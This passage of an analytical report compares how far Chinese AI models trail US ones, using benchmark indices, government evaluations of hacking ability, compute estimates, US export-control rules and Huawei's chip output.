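GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore about 14 times V4's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 0.9/0.1, or 9. V4's odds are then 9/14, or about 0.64, so it solves the task about 39% of the time (0.64/1.64).

The same 14-fold gap means V4 should succeed about 88% of the time on easier tasks, where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, but only about 7% of the time on harder tasks, where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time.

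This also explains why the benchmark scores look closer than 14 to one. If GPT-5.5 had a 99% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and a 50% chance in the other half, it would score about 75% overall and V4 about 47%, which resembles their real scores on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.5's odds of success calculated from those averages are only about three times V4's, although they are 14 times V4's on every task.

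The figure of 14 is uncertain because CAISI gives both models a margin of 28 points either way. If the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between about 11 and 18. A bigger problem is that the formula uses a single ability score for each model. V4 was clearly better at mathematics than at hacking, so the 39% is probably too low for a mathematics problem and too high for a task like those in PortBench.

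### Raschka's calculation from December 2026

The most recent estimate is also one of the lowest. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with closed ones on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models. The firm's *AI Trends* describes the index as another application of item response theory, so it works much like CAISI's scale but uses a different set of tests.

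Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, compared the date a model's weights became public with the date a closed model first matched or exceeded its score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368.

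Raschka's starting point slightly exaggerates the lag of some Chinese models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That delay may account for up to 11 of the 95 days he gives for K3. He also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. When a US lab keeps a strong model private for several months, its Chinese competitors look closer than they are.

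Others put Chinese models further back. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was about six months behind, and at least four, partly because he expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. In *Podcast #21*, a 2 December discussion for the newsletter Interconnects (Brand and Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert said that Chinese open-weight models had been four to six months behind, "depending how you measure".

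### Why release dates make the lag jump

The lag grows by one day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, then drops suddenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29 days further behind in early December than in early November, even though the model was no worse. In the most extreme case in Epoch's data, the lag grew for 14 months until a Chinese model matched GPT-4.

This is one reason to be careful with a lag measured on a model's release day, when its developer usually compares best with its rivals. Epoch's average over all days includes the long waits between releases. CAISI's trend lines also smooth out the jumps, but only if both countries' models improve at a steady pace.

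A small change in score can also move the lag by months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points higher on Epoch's index, it would have matched the US models of late 2025. The first US models to beat those came out on 5 February 2026, so its lag would have been about two and a half months instead of five. Two points is well within Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6, which runs from 148 to 159.

### Why the same lag can hide a growing gap

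A lag in months depends on when US models reached the Chinese model's level, not on how much they have improved since. Three days after Moonshot released K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap between K2.6 and OpenAI's best model grew from 6.1 to 7.8 points, but K2.6 was still five months behind.

The same lag in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mowshowitz thought K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now". Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. A seven-month lag amounts to about 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one.

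Even if the lag in months stays constant, the difference in what the models can do can grow. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01, estimates that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a six-month lag would mean that US models could handle tasks nearly three times as long as Chinese models could.

Suppose US models can do two-hour tasks and Chinese models can do 42-minute tasks. A year later, the US models could do 16-hour tasks and the Chinese models could do tasks of less than six hours. The lag would still be six months and the ratio of task lengths would be the same, but the difference would have grown from a little over an hour to about ten hours. A customer with 30-minute tasks would hardly notice, but one with a 12-hour task would have to buy from a US lab.

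### Has the lag narrowed since 2023?

| Measure | Earlier lag | Most recent lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 14 months in spring 2024; about 8 months in December 2025 | About 5 months in April 2026 (Kimi K2.6) |
| CAISI, all areas | 8 months in May 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 6 months in July 2026 (GLM-5.2) |
| Raschka, on release | 130 days in January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) | 64 days in November 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 93 days by 3 December |
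| UK AISI, cybersecurity only | 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months in mid-2026 |

The lag has narrowed on all of these measures, but only Epoch's goes back to 2023. By Epoch's measure, the lag is much shorter than it was before May 2024, but it hasn't shrunk steadily since then. It had been as short as four months before it rose to eight in late 2025.

Open-weight models as a group fell slightly further behind. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months for the period up to October 2025, compared with four in 2026. The two figures are an imperfect measure of China's progress, because Meta's Llama models were among the best open-weight models in the earlier years.

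CAISI's trend is the hardest to interpret, because the agency published its two estimates within about ten weeks of each other and changed the tests in between. Raschka's figures fall from one Chinese release to the next: 130 days for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. But these figures cover only a few prominent models, at the times when the lag was shortest. By early December the lag had grown almost back to what it was when K3's weights came out.

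UK AISI's results are better evidence of recent narrowing because the institute compared open-weight models with closed ones in both periods and found a shorter lag in 2026. GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 4.3 months earlier, and it was also closest to Opus 4.6 in CAISI's separate cybersecurity tests. Clark adds that the lag was somewhat longer when UK AISI had the models carry out extended attacks instead of short, separate tasks.

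## Why do some comparisons show near parity and others a wide gap?

Comparisons tend to show near parity when they are based on which of two answers people prefer, or on tests where all the best models do well. The gap is much wider on research-level science, hacking and long tasks that a model must carry out alone. Some published percentages also mean less than they appear to because of the scales they use.

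### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview was rated 1,464, according to TNW's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

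Arena's ratings use the same chess-style scale as CAISI's overall scores. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the chance that a user prefers its answer, leaving out ties, is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 39, P is about 0.56, so users would prefer Claude's answer to ByteDance's about 56 times in 100, which is a small lead.

Expressing the difference as a percentage is misleading because the rating scale has an arbitrary zero point. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would become 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would become 8.4%, though users' preferences would be the same in both cases. Even a US model that won ten votes out of eleven would be only 27% ahead on the present scale.

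The 2.7% gap is a percentage of an Arena rating, so it can't be compared with the 2023 gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, which are differences in benchmark scores. TNW makes this comparison when it says the gap collapsed. On Arena, the gap was smaller a year earlier. An AI-generated summary in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1 0.4% behind the best US model in February 2025, which is about 6 points, or a US win rate of 51%.

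Arena's votes also provide little evidence of how models do on very hard problems. Few voters could check a long proof, and many ask for things that both models can do, in which case they may choose the answer with the better style or layout.

### Bloomberg's 6% and 3%

Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap between Chinese and US models on benchmarks that score whether answers are correct. It put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. TNW attributes the change to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had topped a ranking for agentic coding.

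In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that the gap had fallen to around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. The article, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), gives the same 9% for May, so the two figures probably belong to one series.

Both apparently describe how far the best Chinese scores trail the best US scores. TNW mentions LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions, but neither article says which scores Bloomberg compared or how it calculated the percentage.

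A percentage gap makes more sense for benchmark scores than for Arena ratings, since a model can score zero on a benchmark. But the percentage gap shrinks as models approach full marks. If a US model scored 95 and a Chinese model scored 92, the Chinese score would be only 3% lower, but the Chinese model would fail eight questions in every hundred while the US model would fail five.

V4.1 Flash was much further behind on harder tests. An October update of the model scored 32 on the revised Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 45% below Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

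### How new tests widened the gap

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on several tests. It is separate from the firm's Progress Index, which Raschka used to measure the lag. The revision on 27 October changed the ranking of models that were themselves only days or weeks old:

| Model | Score on 23 October | Score on 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
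| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

Kimi's score fell nine points in four days, and its gap with Opus 5.5 grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi's earlier score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which ranked it fourth in the world. The other earlier scores come from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

Artificial Analysis had removed three tests, added two and replaced three others with revised versions. In one of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0, models must change real open-source software and are graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. The other, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 scientific research tasks. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. In September, Artificial Analysis had already added more private tests "to prevent gaming".

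The published scores and weights show where most of the 12-point gap comes from:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

HLE-Diamond tests difficult reasoning and specialist knowledge, and CritPt tests research-level physics. All four tests were new or revised, and together they account for about 11 of the 12 points. The two models were nearly level overall on the other half of the index. Kimi scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming and other command-line work.

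As with CAISI's results, tuning to public tests may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. More than half of the gap comes from HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, two tests whose questions are not private according to Artificial Analysis' description of its methods. Labs had little time to prepare for Terminal-Bench-Science because it was new, but HLE-Diamond is a refined version of a benchmark they had known for well over a year.

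Harder questions widen the gap even if nobody has cheated. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 percentage points. If both could solve all 30 of the easier questions, the gap on the full test would be about 15 points.

Which version of the index is more useful depends on what the reader needs AI to do. A company that wants help with routine office work may learn more from the easier questions, while a laboratory that wants AI to do research should look at the harder ones. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng defends the revision in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (roughly "Why are US models ahead again?", 2026), arguing that a leading model should now be able to program, do science and work on its own for long periods.

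The gap has since grown to 18 points. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that Fable 5.2, released in November, scores 65 and ranks first. Qi reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, one point more than at its October launch, and ranks twelfth, with no Chinese model in the top ten. This time the gap grew mainly because Anthropic released a better model.

### Kimi K3: a near tie and a clear defeat

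Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, along with its results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. At K3's release, GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old and Fable 5 about five weeks old. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on the version of its index then in use, with 57 points to Fable 5's 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59.

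Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Axios noted that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), and that it cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. Markets also reacted sharply.

scaling01 was less impressed, because of what Moonshot had left out. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agents. None tested hacking or very long documents, and there was hardly any serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI's early results put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. By scaling01's calculation, K3 was about a month and a half behind the US on Artificial Analysis' index and about five months behind on Epoch's.

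K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase, a test that Moonshot could not have chosen or practised on. In it, a model uses thousands of private files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rates K3 at 1,543, just below Fable 5's 1,574 and well above Opus 4.8's 1,347. K3 met 51% of the marking criteria and Fable 5 met 56%. But K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, despite its lower prices.

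A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, one of the subjects missing from Moonshot's list. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The most capable US models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven out of ten.

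The gap was even wider in a test of 41 software vulnerabilities. The best US models achieved the most serious outcome on an average of 20, and K3 on none. K3 still did better overall than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To measure the US models' full ability, the institutes had switched off the safeguards that normally apply to the public versions. An attacker might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger US model that refuses.

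The institutes call these results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. The simulated network also had no defenders, so completing the attack does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. Even so, K3 was far behind the best US models at hacking, despite coming within three points of the world leader on a general index.

### Where Chinese models are level, and where they trail

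Chinese companies are probably closest to parity in video generation. In June, Wang Lingyi reviewed user reports, downloads and company announcements (Wang (2026), *别再问追没追上*, roughly "Stop asking whether they have caught up"). Wang found that ByteDance's Seedance and the video company Kuaishou's Kling were much nearer to their Western rivals than Chinese language models were. Both video models still trailed on long professional videos, built-in sound and consistency between shots. By December, Qi placed Seedance among the world's leading video models.

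Chinese models could also have an advantage in Chinese-language work, according to Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a government research academy for information technology. He said they were broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic abilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and using tools, China Daily reports. Artificial Analysis' main index tests models mostly in English, so it would largely miss an advantage in Chinese.

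Wang puts Alibaba's Qwen among the world's best models that can run on a good home computer. People choose these models because they are cheap, private and good enough, not because they rival the best large ones. Wang also thinks Chinese models are close to the leaders at extracting information from documents, but one of the examples is a single user's test in which Qwen did about as well as GPT-4o, a US model from 2024.

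Chinese models' advantage in cost per task is less secure. In August, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' index at about three cents per task, according to Willison. Higher-scoring models cost between 40 cents and $3. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November, showed no Chinese models on the cost frontier, the set of models for which no alternative was both cheaper and better. The models on it all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

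Many of the best US models are still expensive. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the revised index at $1.27 per task, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per token. A low price per token also doesn't save money if a model needs many more tokens to finish the job, as K3 did on AA-Briefcase.

Chinese models have the most trouble with long tasks they carry out alone. In the user reports that Wang collected, the models could edit a single file or answer a single question very well, but lost track of their instructions when a job took hours or involved many files and tools. Some of these failures came from the surrounding software. In one case, a bug in a program for running Qwen3 shortened the number 50306 to 503. Wang expected Chinese models to take another one to two years to catch up in long, complex programming work.

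User reports are uneven evidence, and Wang acknowledges that it is hard to see what happens inside Chinese companies. But Chinese models have shown a similar weakness in tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved about half as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, and DeepSeek V4 did badly on CAISI's held-out tests in the spring. K3's result on AA-Briefcase and K3.1 Pro's on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are important exceptions, so the weakness does not appear on every long task or private test.

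### What public tests cannot see

Labs often use their best models internally before anyone outside can test them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had the model Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April as part of a restricted programme. Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates was about as capable, reached the top of Artificial Analysis' public ranking on 9 June.

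For about three and a half months, including when CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April, comparisons of publicly available models probably understated Anthropic's capabilities. The period may have been shorter, because scaling01 is not certain that the February version of Mythos Preview was the same as the one Anthropic later described.

The gap also depends on whether a comparison counts models that have been released but are unavailable. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis still ranked Fable 5 first with 60 points, although nobody could use it. The best available US model, Opus 4.8, had 56, and the best open-weight Chinese models had 44. The US lead over those Chinese models was therefore 16 points with Fable 5 included and 12 without it.

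When K3 came out in July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. By September the companies had released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both scored 53 and K3 scored 44, according to an Artificial Analysis announcement archived by The Code, so K3's distance from the leader had grown from 3 points to 9 in about two months. The tests had also changed. On the new tests, Fable 5 led K3 by 6 points, which suggests that about half of the increase came from the new tests and half from the new models.

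Chinese labs may also have private models stronger than the ones they release, and outsiders have no good way to compare them with the American ones. Qi thinks private models may matter more than public rankings in the long run, because a lab can use its best model to develop the next one. He says there is not yet enough evidence that this has given US labs a lasting advantage in research speed.

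## How large is the gap in computing power?

The United States has added about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. The gap between individual labs is probably wider, and one leading Chinese researcher puts it at 10 to 100 times. Estimates from 2025 of the gap in computing power used to train a single model range from about 4 times to more than 100 times. People often confuse these ratios, which can differ because a country can own many chips without any one lab having enough, and a lab with many chips may use only a few to train a given model.

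### Each country's stock of AI chips

Researchers usually add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that this means dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory, networking and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in those areas, including most Chinese ones.

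Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), the most recent national estimate, puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records and domestic production data.

China's share is lower when measured by ownership. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest US cloud companies. The Chinese share had been falling, though these companies didn't necessarily have fewer chips, because the world's total roughly tripled that year.

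The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips, which explains some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. That implies China has around 2 million H100-equivalents in total, which would raise its share of ownership to 7% or 8%.

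Evidence about smuggling comes largely from indictments, journalism and mismatched trade statistics. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

None of these figures counts the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which may be the most important omission.

### What individual labs have

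Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five big US labs had at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together:

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
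| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, three times China's whole stock. OpenAI alone had nearly as much compute as China, and about 17 times as much as two years earlier. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their parent companies own huge numbers of chips and don't disclose how many go to the labs.

Epoch AI has not yet published comparable estimates for Chinese labs, but China's total stock of AI chips gives a rough idea of the minimum gap. If the eight leading Chinese labs had shared all of those chips equally, each would have had about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the US labs' average. Many of the chips belong to other companies and government bodies, so the gap in domestic chips is larger. Chinese labs also rent computing power abroad, which narrows the gap by an unknown amount.

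In January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said US labs had roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs, according to eWeek. He knew how much his own lab had but could only estimate the amount at US labs.

A figure of one-twentieth of US compute, attributed to Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, is less reliable. It comes from the unauthenticated transcript of his meeting with investors, and The Low Down's excerpts don't include it. There, Liang says only that OpenAI and Anthropic started earlier, "with more capital and more cards", and that China has too many companies building foundation models, which spreads its resources thin. Still, one-twentieth is well within Lin's range. A lab with a twentieth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have had about 87,000 H100-equivalents.

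Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds chips with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to xAI's parent company, SpaceX.

The gap in research compute may be wider than the gap in total compute. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Lin said that meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of his team's compute. If a Chinese lab had a twentieth of OpenAI's compute and could spare only a fifth of it for research, OpenAI would have 50 times as much research compute.

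### How much compute goes into one model

Epoch AI has also estimated the training compute of many 2025 models. Its capabilities index shows how little this can reveal about the quality of the result:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
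| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 141.8 |

Dividing Grok 4's figure by Kimi K2 Thinking's gives one of the widest gaps in the table:

(5.0 × 10²⁶) / (4.2 × 10²⁴) ≈ 119

But xAI trained with far more compute than anyone else on the list. GPT-5 was the better model, and it used only about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and about 4 times as much as Qwen3-Max. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much as DeepSeek's model and scored lower. The 120-to-1 ratio between two particular models is therefore a poor summary of the gap between the two industries.

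The 2025 ratio is also out of date, since all six models are from that year. There seem to be no public estimates of similar quality for the flagship models of late 2026. Labs in both countries have probably used much more compute since 2025, so the ratio doesn't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then by these estimates Horinger could repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking in about a day and a half, but would need six months to train Grok 4. Colossus 2 could train Grok 4 in less than two weeks. Chinese labs easily have enough computing power to train models like those they built in 2025, but they would find it much harder to run several very large experiments at once, or to repeat one that failed.

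### How the US export controls work

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, decides which products companies need a licence to export. It sets performance thresholds for AI chips and has usually refused licences to export chips above them to China. The rules also apply to many chips made outside the United States with US technology, including those that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. Separate controls cover the machines that make advanced chips, as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

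The thresholds gave Nvidia a reason to design weaker chips for China. Its H20 had far less processing power than the H100 but plenty of memory bandwidth, which made it useful for inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well. The administration relented that summer, but by then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that Nvidia sold no H20s in China during the quarter ending in July 2025.

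On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, which has as much processing power as the H100 and more memory. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January by allowing case-by-case review of license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

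The rule in the Federal Register sets strict conditions. A seller may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to US customers, buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States. Beijing also limits H200 imports, so the change in US policy has added less to China's stock of chips than it could have.

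Meanwhile, US policy on chip exports to other countries kept changing. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. This left many companies unsure which older rules still applied, particularly a 2023 requirement to get a licence before shipping chips to a Chinese company's operations in a third country. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement had been in force all along.

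The 2023 requirement left a large loophole. A Chinese lab could not easily buy restricted chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from the data centre's owner. Epoch AI noted that US rules generally permitted this if the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The Commerce Department mostly closed that loophole on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The rule also covers a few other countries under US arms embargoes.

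"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as 15,832 units:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Under the assumptions above, training Kimi K2 Thinking on 750 H100s would take more than five months. The limit allows ordinary business use but leaves hardly any room for training a competitive model.

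The law firm Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the rule harder to evade. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. An operator that later starts serving Chinese customers also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them. Because advanced chips could be diverted to China, the rule also requires licences to ship them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying US-owned companies.

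Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", which is a strong threat to a business that expects to buy more Nvidia chips, though not an order to disconnect customers. Morrison Foerster also says some of the agency's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January. The rule's full effect was therefore still unclear in early December.

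### What Moonshot could lose

Moonshot seems very dependent on Nvidia chips abroad. They were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to reporting by The Information cited by KIberblick. Even with access to them, the company was short of compute. Four days after Moonshot released K3 in July, the South China Morning Post reported that the company had paused new subscriptions because of surging demand and a lack of chips (Shen (2026), *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

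Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects this interval to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). K3 came out in July 2026, so Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. The rule could also further delay Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, according to the same story.

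This forecast comes from anonymous sources and describes a worst case. Moonshot might get some licensed capacity, buy H200s if both governments allow it, or make do with Chinese chips. But the forecast is plausible, because a lab that trains models and serves customers with the same small supply of chips can't move them all to training. If K4 were six months late and no other Chinese lab released something better in the meantime, China's lag would grow by six months.

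Other labs have also used chips overseas. The Business Times, citing the New York Times, reports that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Within days of the rule taking effect, owners of Asian data centres were looking for US customers to replace Chinese ones, so they apparently expect the rule to work.

### Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers

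Chinese labs that lose access to US chips will need Chinese ones, and Huawei makes more of those than anyone else. Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| 2026 chips in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Newest chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
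| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker, so it will supply less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%. The gap is smaller relative to price. Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computation per dollar as Huawei's chip, and the two are roughly level on memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chips are therefore more competitive than the table first suggests for work that depends mainly on moving data, including much of inference.

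Memory is the tightest limit on production. China's main memory maker, CXMT, was only starting to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity in 2026. Huawei has responded by building two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and handles the part of inference in which a model reads the user's request. The 950DT has HBM, which helps more when the model writes its answer. Epoch AI thinks about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. It expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

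The other limit is manufacturing. Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC has to expose each layer several times with older machines, which is slow and spoils more chips. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's latest chips fits 224 million. Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

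Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei accounted for about half of that, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026). Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026. But even if all the other Chinese firms combined matched Huawei's output, China would produce less than 8% as much compute as Nvidia. That comparison leaves out Google and Amazon, which also design large numbers of AI chips.

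A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions. By these figures, they still hadn't done so more than a year later.

### Has anyone trained a frontier model on Chinese chips?

Running a finished model on Chinese chips is now fairly routine. Training one is harder, because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training.

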